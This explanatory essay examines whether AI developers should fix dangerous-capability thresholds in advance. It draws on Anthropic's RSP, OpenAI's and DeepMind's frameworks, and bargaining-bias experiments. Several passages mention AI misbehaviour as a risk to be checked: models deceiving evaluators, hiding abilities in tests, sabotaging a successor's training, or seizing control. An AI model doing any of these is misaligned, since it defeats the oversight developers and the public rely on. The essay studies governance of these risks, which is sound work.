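# Capability thresholds fixed in advance as a check on AI developers' judgment of their own models

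## What a capability threshold is and why developers publish them

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI model should trigger a set response from its developer. The response may be tighter security, limits on who can use the model, or a halt to its release or further training. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which also describe the tests, the safeguards and the procedure for deciding. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. A company writes a threshold before it has a model that could reach it, when it does not yet know which conclusion about the model will cost it money.

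Developers need thresholds fixed in advance because they learn what a model can do largely by testing it after training. Anthropic once asked readers to imagine a car industry in which each new model had some chance of developing a dangerous new power, such as a rocket boost. AI developers also do most of the inspecting themselves. They run the tests, decide what the results mean, and bear the consequences if the results are bad. Those consequences can be significant. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), safety requirements slow the company's releases, and it has paused internal training and held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its own standards. A developer avoids all of this if it finds that its model is safe enough. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on general-purpose AI, notes that there is no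 established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

### Honest bias and false reporting

A developer can wrongly clear its own model in two ways. Its staff may sincerely come to believe the convenient conclusion that the model is safe, or they may know it is unsafe and publish a different conclusion.

Psychologists call the sincere kind motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that people who want a particular conclusion recall, form and weigh beliefs in whatever way seems most likely to lead to it. She added that they can reach that conclusion only if they can construct a reasonable-looking justification for it. Kunda wrote about individuals, so applying her argument to a company is an inference, though a plausible one. Suppose a model does worryingly well on a test of biological knowledge. Honest staff could find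 respectable grounds for discounting the score, such as that the questions were too easy or that the company had set its threshold too low. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (the document of test results that accompanies a release) allowed for the second explanation. It said that a pass on the misuse tests would start a discussion with experts about "whether the model presents a true risk or the thresholds are too conservative". This was a reasonable policy for new and untried tests, but it also left the threshold open to argument after the result came in.

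A threshold fixed in advance removes some of those justifications. The company can still say the threshold was wrong, but it has to change the threshold publicly to act on that.

A company willing to knowingly publish false scores can do so as easily with a precise threshold as with a vague one. The remedy is for someone else to run the tests or see the raw results. A written rule helps only a little, by giving an employee a specific violation to report. Outsiders can't tell from the published claim whether a company misjudged its model or lied, because in both cases it says the model is below the threshold.

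### The parts of a commitment

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on the early development of these ideas in 2023, and he has encouraged companies to adopt them. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he set out what he calls an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to put them there. His main example concerns a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on building chemical or biological weapons. A full commitment of this sort has six parts:

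1. the danger, meaning the harm in the world that the developer wants to prevent;
2. the threshold wording, which describes the ability that would make the harm likely;
3. the proxy test, a measurable task that stands in for the real danger;
4. the person who decides whether the model has reached the threshold;
5. the required response;
6. the rule for amending the document.

The danger in Karnofsky's example is that a model able to do the work of an expert adviser would make rare expertise available to anyone with access to the model. Few people know how to make such weapons, and fewer still also want to. He cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus with a published genome. Karnofsky calls the danger from such a model a hypothesis. When he wrote, researchers were still testing whether a remote adviser could guide a novice through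 the work, and he acknowledges that tight controls on materials such as synthetic DNA might stop even a well-advised amateur.

Karnofsky's (2024) threshold wording is unusually specific. The model must be able to advise a malicious actor interactively, well enough that the actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. According to the notes, the actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 percent. The notes do not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* also compares the companies' own early wordings, which were looser. Google DeepMind wrote of a model "significantly enabling a non-expert", OpenAI of "meaningfully improved assistance", and Anthropic of access that would "substantially increase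 the risk" of deliberate catastrophe. Each threshold depends on an adverb, and two honest readers of the same test results could disagree about whether it applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, still refers to systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds.

In an ideal test of this threshold, a developer would recruit determined people without expertise, give them basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. That would be a crime, so developers look for substitutes. They could have volunteers do laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. They could also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, see where the advice helps most, and build quicker tests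 from the transcripts. When Karnofsky wrote, the most common method was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was far cheaper.

If any model with a dangerous ability would pass an easy test, then a model that fails the test lacks the ability. A model that passes may or may not have it. Easy tests can therefore rule out the ability while models are weak, but they give no reassurance once models pass them. Karnofsky proposed that developers also prepare "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. He concedes that even these tests don't fully reproduce real-world conditions, but argues that if a model did well on them, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability and act accordingly.

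Even the one-way inference holds only if the failure is genuine. A model can fail because it lacks the ability, or because poor prompts or too few tools kept testers from bringing the ability out, which is called elicitation. In the Claude 3 model card, Anthropic reported that some results suggested it had under-elicited the model, but it still concluded, with the agreement of its expert consultants, that the model had not met its biological risk thresholds. That conclusion may well have been right, but outsiders had little except the company's word about how hard it had tried.

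Developers also try to design tests that trigger well before a model becomes dangerous. The first RSP had Anthropic test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. If a test triggers at level E, the danger should then begin no lower than 6E. A model just below E would not trigger the test, but its next test would come by 4E, before the danger point. This works only if someone knows where the danger begins on that scale. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one.

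So far, the companies themselves decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company then does with the model. The officer also judges what the policy means. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Boards and committees let more people examine a decision, but they belong to the organisations that stand to gain from it.

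Karnofsky's required response has two parts. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice. It may store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who holds the weights can strip out the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even keep the model. When he wrote, nobody knew how to make models refuse harmful requests reliably, so the commitment relied mainly on the promise to wait. Some frameworks were much vaguer about the response than about the threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Google DeepMind's first version listed possible safeguards without specifying which went with which threshold, and left that to be decided case by case.

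The amendment rule gets the least attention, but it determines how firmly the other five parts bind. Karnofsky expected companies to keep refining their commitments and described the effort as "experimenting and prototyping". Under the current RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and Anthropic's board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic promises to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and to record what changed. The rule requires no waiting period, so a threshold could in principle change on the day a model would have crossed it. The RSP went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

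### How the frameworks spread

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, first suggested responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company to publish one, on 19 September 2023. That first version covered only catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's most notable part as a commitment to pause scaling its models or delay deploying them whenever its safety measures fell behind.

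In December 2023, OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded each tracked risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would deploy a model only if the risk left after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or below. By mid-2024, Google DeepMind had followed with its Frontier Safety Framework, whose thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels.

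Governments then took up the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The number of signatories later grew to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20, including all three Chinese companies, had not published the framework they had promised.

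*International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates the frameworks of 12 developers, including Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI as well as the first three. More than half of the 12 first appeared in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The frameworks differ a great deal. Meta's top level calls for development to stop, while Nvidia's highest risk score calls for a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee (the example given is the company's own AI ethics committee). Some frameworks have no capability threshold at all. METR found capability thresholds in nine of 12 policies and conditions for halting development in eight, according to a count cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

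California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all now build on these documents, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. But the documents are still changing. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Companies publish thresholds voluntarily, and they emphasize planning as a reason. A security team can use a stated threshold to work out what it must have ready and roughly when, and Anthropic has said that several of its teams had to step up hiring to meet the standard for its next safety level in time. Karnofsky also saw the commitments as a way to try out rules that regulators might later adopt. Thresholds can also win support from people who disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive, because they require safeguards soon if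 such models come soon and little beyond testing if they never come. But because a threshold requires so little while it is far off, it is easy to adopt then, and the number of companies that have published one is weak evidence of how they will behave once it requires them to act.

### Where opinion divides

Some people want developers to fix their danger criteria early and keep to them, because this precommitment leaves developers less room to explain away a worrying result later. Others would leave developers discretion because, as Anthropic now argues, nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will suffice. A third group would have outsiders set or enforce the thresholds, because vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept its word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray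 and colleagues, 2025) draws that conclusion about vague commitments from a study of 12 frameworks.

Much of the disagreement depends on the evidence about four questions. The first is what happened in other fields when people fixed criteria in advance and then had to abide by them. The second is whether anyone outside a company can tell that its model has crossed a threshold. The third is what developers did when their models reached or came near their thresholds, as some already have, because this bears on how far such promises can be trusted. The fourth is whether a company that revises a threshold has learned something about the danger or is retreating from a promise that had become hard to keep.

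## The case for fixing danger criteria in advance

Several of the people who first argued for early thresholds also helped companies write them. METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) a week after Anthropic's first policy came out. METR wanted each developer to name the specific observations about a model that would indicate that further scaling is unsafe. Scaling here covers any gain in what a model can do, including gains from better tools or prompting.

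Some of these advocates have ties to the companies. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic and took part in drafting its policy. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage. METR advises companies on their frameworks. Their claims about benefits therefore need some checking, but they are also frank about the limits. METR, Karnofsky, Hubinger and Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the original idea, all say that the voluntary promises have to be followed by regulation.

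### A pause with a condition for ending it

When campaigners called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Hubinger (2023) replied in *RSPs are pauses done right* that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it. Campaigners could ask developers and governments to adopt that condition as a rule, which is a more definite request than "pause". Hubinger had some sympathy for people who wanted a permanent stop but thought it unrealistic, partly because it would take away value that companies and governments already had. A threshold would take away only value they might have later, which he thought they would give up much more readily.

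Hubinger described one way this could go well, in which developers promise to stop scaling when a model reaches a stated capability and to resume only when they meet stated safety targets. At first they rely on capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried. He believed that developers could make these reliable with careful engineering and fine-tuning (extra training to bring out the ability). Nobody knew how to do reliable safety evaluations, which test whether a model *would* try. He therefore wanted each policy to openly leave the safety test for the most powerful models unspecified. Researchers would specify it once they could inspect a model's internal workings well enough to rule out deception. Until then, a developer whose model might be able to seize control would have to stop scaling and put its resources into that research. Meanwhile,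 governments would turn the voluntary policies into law.

Hubinger did not claim that events would go this way by default. A reader who returned to the essay in early 2025 thought the plan looked worse than before. Even Anthropic had not yet added requirements for its next safety level, and the reader thought it unlikely that 80 percent of companies would have reasonable policies if powerful AI came soon. The reader also doubted that voluntary policies would make a company pause on its own until it was reasonably safe. The legal step in Hubinger's story has partly happened, because laws in California, New York and the EU now build on the frameworks.

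Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, guessed that a very good policy, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold. He reasoned that clear signs of dangerous ability would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that a developer with realistic requirements would then either manage the danger or pause. A commenter on the post called the figure wild, because much of the variation in how AI turns out may depend on how hard the underlying problem is, and nobody has data that could settle this. Christiano thought the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately. Karnofsky, in *We're not ready*, likewise described a pause that would end only when developers could proceed with negligible catastrophic risk, and thought it could last decades. Both treat thresholds as a compromise that more people might accept.

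The compromise is useful only if developers act on their thresholds. Writing the criteria early might make that more likely in four ways, although the advocates do not spell out all of them. People may judge more fairly before they know what they stand to gain. A fixed criterion prevents developers from choosing among interpretations of the results after seeing them. A public promise lets outsiders see when a developer breaks it. Staff who know that safeguards will be required also have a reason to build them early.

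### Judging before the stakes are known

The most direct evidence on whether people judge more fairly before they know their own interest comes from experiments about a traffic accident. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of subjects negotiated a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a car driver. Autor's MIT lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the design. Both subjects read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and knew that the other had the same pages. Each then guessed how much a judge who had read the material awarded, and stated what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. A guess within $5,000 of the real award earned a $1 bonus, so subjects had a reason to be accurate.

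They then had 30 minutes to settle. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money. The two sides submitted bids every five minutes, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees whenever the bids failed to overlap. If they never agreed, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied.

The experimenters told some subjects whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before they read the case. They told the others only after they had read it and made their guesses, just before negotiating. Pairs who knew their roles from the start reached agreement less often. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis controlled for differences in how the two sides saw the case. This suggests that learning the role early made agreement less likely by changing what people believed about the evidence.

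Earlier studies had found that subjects with more biased guesses settled less often, but perhaps some people are simply both biased and stubborn. The change of order also answered this objection. The experimenters controlled when each subject learned their role, so personality could not easily explain the result. They designed the experiment around the hypothesis that people find it easier to read new information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. A threshold serves a similar purpose by having a developer write down its estimate of what would be dangerous before it finds out which answer it would prefer.

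Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the same case to test a remedy in *Creating Convergence*. Their subjects were 98 business students who knew their roles before reading the case and bargained for points towards a course grade. In the control group, 65 percent of pairs settled. In the other group, the experimenters asked each subject to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating, and 96 percent of pairs settled. The average gap between what plaintiffs and defendants expected the judge to award was $21,783 in the control group and $4,676 in the other group.

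The same researchers had previously tried just telling people about the bias, which had no effect on the bias or the settlement rate. Subjects expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. So a company that trains its evaluators to watch for wishful thinking may not gain much. But the success of the list complicates the case for thresholds, because the subjects who made it knew which side they were on and still lost most of their bias. A developer might get some of the same benefit by having its staff write out the best argument that a new model is dangerous, without fixing any criterion beforehand.

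Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. They again found fewer settlements when subjects knew their roles first, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original. When they combined the new and old data in a Bayesian analysis, most of the weight moved to the hypothesis of no effect. They still judged the replication successful because the results were largely in line with the original. Subjects' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of role order on settlement. The direction of the effect seems to warrant medium confidence at best, and its size is uncertain.

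Complicated evidence may make the problem worse. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that extra background information made negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome more self-serving in a simulated labour dispute. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review of this research by Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. A developer with a long file of test results on a new model has many opportunities to evaluate them selectively.

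A developer, though, is never quite like a subject who doesn't know their role. When it writes the threshold, it knows that it sells models and that a lenient threshold will suit it. It doesn't yet know which wording will clear a particular model, or what a delay will cost when the results arrive. That ignorance is useful, but it shrinks as the danger gets closer. A company that rewrites its biological threshold a month before a launch, when it already has early scores, is more like the subjects who knew their side before they opened the file.

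### Fixing one reading of the threshold

Suppose a threshold refers to "significant uplift" for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. A developer could reasonably take this to mean any of the following:

- novices with the model do better on laboratory tasks than novices with a search engine;
- they do well enough to complete the whole process, rather than some of its steps;
- the model adds something to what people can already get from other models;
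- its advice is as good as an expert's when an experiment goes wrong;
- it still does well on problems that it could not have memorised from its training data.

Each of these readings is reasonable. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), says that companies often ask METR whether tests measure an increase in risk beyond what the internet already allowed. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, warns that a model can appear to have a dangerous ability when it has only memorised similar tasks. An honest evaluator might raise either point about a bad result.

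Suppose each of the five readings has a 30 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the developer commits to one reading in advance, its chance of error is 30 percent. If it can choose after seeing the results, it will wrongly clear the model whenever at least one reading does. If the readings err independently, all five catch the danger with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the chance of error is about 83 percent. Even with only two readings to choose from, it would be 51 percent.

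Staff can arrive at a welcome reading of the evidence without lying. They only need to keep looking when a reading gives them an unwelcome answer and stop when one gives them a welcome answer. Each step may be sensible, and they may have defended the final reading anyway. Medical researchers guard against the same freedom by registering their main outcome before a trial.

The 83 percent figure depends heavily on the five readings erring independently. If they always err together, perhaps because they all rely on the same flawed laboratory task, the error rate stays at 30 percent however the company chooses among them. Real readings probably fall somewhere between. If they err together in half of cases and independently in the other half, the figure is about 57 percent. All these numbers are invented. They illustrate how the freedom to choose can do damage, but they don't measure how often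 a real company has used it.

Fixing a reading in advance also doesn't make it more accurate, so the error is still 30 percent. A more cautious developer could commit in advance to treat a model as safe only if all five readings clear it. If the readings are independent, this would cut the error to 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each reading wrongly flags a safe model 10 percent of the time, at least one of the five will do so 41 percent of the time. METR shared this worry and said it was not certain that anyone could build tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. Either rule gives outsiders something definite to argue about before the results are known, which they don't get when the company chooses later.

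Thresholds fixed in advance need precise wording, and the early policies had some. Christiano praised Anthropic's first policy for naming concrete evaluation results that would move the company to its next safety level. He thought there was a well over 90 percent chance that this threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, though he called the evaluations "extremely rough and preliminary".

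Developers can also lose the benefit through how they report results. Painter complained that the documents companies publish with their models easily become exploratory analysis, describing some tests and how the model did. He wanted companies to make a claim that someone could prove wrong. A company would say it had given the model harder and harder tasks until it began to fail, and had therefore found an upper limit on what the model could do. For this to help, outside researchers also have to read the evaluations and check whether the tasks are good stand-ins for the danger, and Painter feared that companies would publish a great deal that nobody would read.

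### Making a breach visible

Without a stated threshold, a critic who objects to a release has to show that the model is dangerous, which takes expertise and often access that the critic lacks. If the company has said what it would do and when, the critic only has to show that it didn't do so, which is usually easier. Christiano expected published policies to give the public and policymakers a focal point for debate and for pressure on developers. He thought it good for a company to claim openly that it was acting responsibly, because critics could then challenge the company if it couldn't defend the claim.

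The audience includes the company's own staff and board. Karnofsky notes that two of the early policies involved the board or the wider company in important decisions, so that more people might notice a violation. METR also asked that policy changes not be rushed or opaque, since a company can avoid a visible breach by changing the rule first.

In its original proposal, METR suggested that a developer might sometimes continue scaling past its own limits, because the world may be no safer if a cautious developer stops and its reckless rivals carry on. To use this exception, the developer would have to believe that the risk from other developers' scaling was unacceptably high, and to have exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the exception and that its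 own scaling was no longer safe.

That last condition keeps the exception compatible with a visible promise. Few companies would want to announce that their product poses an immediate catastrophic risk. Karnofsky gives a looser version, in which a company may stop following its commitments if someone who isn't following them is close to building a more capable model. A company could invoke this version with much less embarrassment. By February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn attention to foreign competition, Painter was hearing many questions about such cases. He thought the policies still needed to specify what would count as lobbying for state intervention, and whether a company would have to tell the public exactly why the risk had become so high.

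Visibility alone may not hurt a company much. An article in the newsletter Transformer generally favours if-then commitments but argues that companies will ignore them under competitive pressure unless someone enforces them. It calls for governments to require companies to write commitments and keep them, without yet prescribing the contents.

### Why a sincere promise can stop being worth keeping

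Economists and philosophers have long studied such promises. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued that people can gain by giving up some of their options, because others then treat them differently. An enemy who sees an army burn the bridge behind it knows that the army cannot retreat, and may decide not to attack.

The philosopher Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses to explain why people bind themselves in advance. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens but knew that their song would make him steer towards the rocks. He had his crew tie him to the mast, block their own ears with wax, and bind him tighter if he begged to be released. He expected his wishes to change for a while, and the plan let his earlier wishes prevail because the crew couldn't hear the song.

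Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a promise can fail even if nobody's wishes change. Suppose a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. People build anyway, because they foresee that once the houses exist, they will be worth protecting. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the policy was best when the government announced it but is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

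A developer's promise to pause can have the same structure. Let B be what the company gains from people believing the promise, such as trust from customers, easier recruitment and more patient regulators. Let p be the chance that a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, and C what the company would lose by waiting if that happens. The company has reason to make the promise, and to mean it, if B is greater than p × C. Once a model has crossed the threshold without the safeguards being ready, the company already has B and faces all of C. It then has reason to keep the promise only if C is less than L, the loss it would suffer from breaking it. L includes damage to its reputation, any legal penalty, and whatever share of the danger the company itself would bear or care about.

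If B is 20, p is 0.1, C is 100 and L is 40, the promise has an expected cost (pC) of 10. That is less than its benefit of 20, so the company sincerely makes it. If the model later crosses the threshold, keeping the promise costs 100 and breaking it costs 40. The managers then have reason to release the model, even if they are the same people with the same values and the model is as dangerous as they had feared.

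If outsiders can do this arithmetic, they should not believe the promise, and B disappears as well. A developer that intends to keep its promise therefore has reason to raise L, for instance by giving a regulator or an independent body the power to stop a release. Publishing a threshold raises L somewhat, but it gives no one else control over the release if the company can amend the document itself.

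Hubinger's point about future value is less reassuring because once a model crosses its threshold, the company has to give up present value, which he says companies resist. Anthropic made this kind of commitment in 2023, when it said it would pause scaling if its safety measures fell behind.

### Preparing safeguards early

A company can also make its promise easier to keep by preparing safeguards early, which lowers C. If the safeguards are nearly finished when a model crosses the threshold, waiting for them might take weeks instead of a year. In the example above, if preparation lowers C from 100 to 30, the company loses less by keeping the promise than by breaking it.

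Painter says managers inside companies tend to see the team that makes models more capable as the source of new products, and security and safety as worthy but separate. In his account, a commitment that ties the next model to stronger security leads managers to hire more security staff, because weak security could one day delay that model. He says he has seen companies put staff and money into security and safety that he does not think they would have otherwise. Karnofsky hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies that can build powerful models only with strong safeguards begin to compete on those safeguards.

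The evidence for this is mostly testimony from people who advise the companies or work for them. The testimony is plausible and consistent with Anthropic's account of its own hiring. But a company with valuable models has commercial reasons to protect them from theft anyway, and nobody has compared similar companies with and without thresholds.

Early preparation is also harder for small firms. Painter says that some companies have reached the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. Someone told him that, to meet the proposed security requirements, a firm might have to halt its research and move its entire team of 30 onto security. For such a firm, the requirements could amount to a pause well before any model crossed a threshold.

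A company also cannot always buy the safeguards it will need. According to METR, a model that could cause human extinction, or sharply accelerate AI research by automating it, might require major advances in the basic science of safety and security. Those advances could take a long time, and how long is hard to predict, so METR said that a policy might have to commit to an indefinite pause until they came. In those cases C may be enormous whatever the company does beforehand, and a voluntary promise would be weakest for the models that METR considered hardest to make safe.

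Planning doesn't need as precise a threshold as the other mechanisms do. A security team can start work before anyone has settled which test result will trigger the requirement. With a vague threshold, a company could therefore keep much of the planning benefit but lose most of the protection against choosing a convenient interpretation.

### Errors that a fixed criterion leaves in place

A developer can be biased when it chooses the criterion. It may know how its current models score and predict how the next one will score, then set the threshold comfortably above both. If it chooses a criterion that misses half of all dangerous models, committing to that criterion locks in the error. People can at least see the criterion and object to it, but the commitment doesn't improve it or settle who should choose it.

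Weak elicitation is a problem even when the criterion is good. The single reading discussed earlier misses 30 percent of dangerous models. If careless testing hides the dangerous ability in half of all dangerous models, the reading catches only 70 percent of the other half, or 35 percent overall, and its miss rate rises from 30 to 65 percent. The company decides how hard to try to elicit the ability after it has the model, so it can regain during testing the discretion it gave up when it fixed the criterion's wording. Karnofsky wants experienced researchers to have the time and resources to get the best performance they can out of a model. Hubinger wanted evidence that developers would not hold back in these tests, such as a commitment to use an external auditor.

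Karnofsky also accepts that testing will probably never completely rule out a dangerous ability, since later improvements may add to what a model can do. By early 2025, Painter thought that almost every danger companies were tracking was getting harder to rule out. METR had built research tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and language models already did about as well on them as people did in the first two hours. Painter suggested that some future thresholds might have to depend on other evidence, such as how people use the models or reports of incidents.

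A company may also write its criteria for the wrong danger. Karnofsky says that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of, and that such commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He replies that many dangers call for the same safeguards, above all strong security for the model's weights, so a developer can prepare usefully without predicting each one. Hubinger goes further and argues that, for extinction risk, it hardly matters which capability a developer measures, because most dangerous abilities should rise together. He adds that researchers can test this and should change course if the abilities do not rise together.

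## The case for keeping discretion

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which no longer promises a pause when safeguards fall behind. Karnofsky, whose primer had set out the if-then commitment, led the rewrite as an Anthropic employee. He and the company argue that people who set a threshold years ahead cannot know how anyone will measure the danger or which safeguards will work. They also argue that a developer that stops alone may only let less careful rivals take the lead, which could leave the world less safe than if it had continued.

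### What Anthropic removed and what it added

Anthropic used to describe the RSP as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It has since removed that language, as GovAI notes in its comparison of the old and new texts, along with the series of stricter safety levels for later models. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already used, but it changed what it promises to do about models more dangerous than those it had at the time.

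Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for abilities that nobody has seen yet. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy instead calls for a strong argument that a model will not make a given catastrophe significantly more likely. For each of four dangerous abilities, the policy lists separately what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Some of them refer to a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation, on which level 4 would protect a model's weights from theft by states.

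| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as the current ones | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous by using or stealing the model |
| Helping better-resourced groups make new weapons, with damage far beyond past catastrophes | Extend the current protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | Make the same argument for well-staffed attackers, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
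| Sabotage by a model that a company relies on heavily, such as tampering with its successor's training | Report the model's abilities and tendencies, and how the company monitors it | Argue strongly that the model won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Pursue a set of research and monitoring goals, and publish the results with outside review | Argue strongly that state-backed users, the company's own insiders and the model itself won't cause a catastrophe |

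The two columns differ most for automated research. In version 3.0, a model reaches that threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI. According to GovAI, the previous policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case for safety earlier, when a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 has no equivalent requirement at that point.

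Anthropic publishes its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it promises to grade itself. One goal is to get better at attacking its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for misconduct by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. It may change them, but says it will strive not to lower a goal simply because it failed to meet it.

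Karnofsky admits that missing a goal will bring embarrassment and poor performance reviews, a weaker threat than having to stop training. He still expects achievable goals to produce more work, and compares this to a runner going faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record.

Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models, plus any internal models that pose significant further risks. The company must state how much risk remains after safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It may argue that risk across the industry is high but that its own models add little, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis. If it does, it must compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go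 ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it without them.

Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model at the automated research threshold and Anthropic has redacted the public copy so heavily that a safety researcher could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They see a nearly complete copy, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, but they cannot stop a release. Karnofsky says that reviewers who are independent enough are hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviews. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to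 request a review at any time.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains three commitments that depend on competitors, and two of these commitments could lead to a delay. Under one of the two, Anthropic will delay development and release if it has or will soon have a model at the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, though it may drop the commitment once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

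The other delay applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument of the same kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed the competitors' overall safety, and will delay until it does. Under the remaining commitment, if a competitor has a significantly better individual safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

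These conditions leave out what may be the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have models that can automate research. One competitor has excellent safeguards, and Anthropic can't tell whether the other's are adequate. Anthropic has no clear lead and lacks strong evidence that *all* its competitors are safe, so neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know which scenario it is in. Because each commitment requires clear or strong evidence, uncertainty usually leaves the company free to continue.

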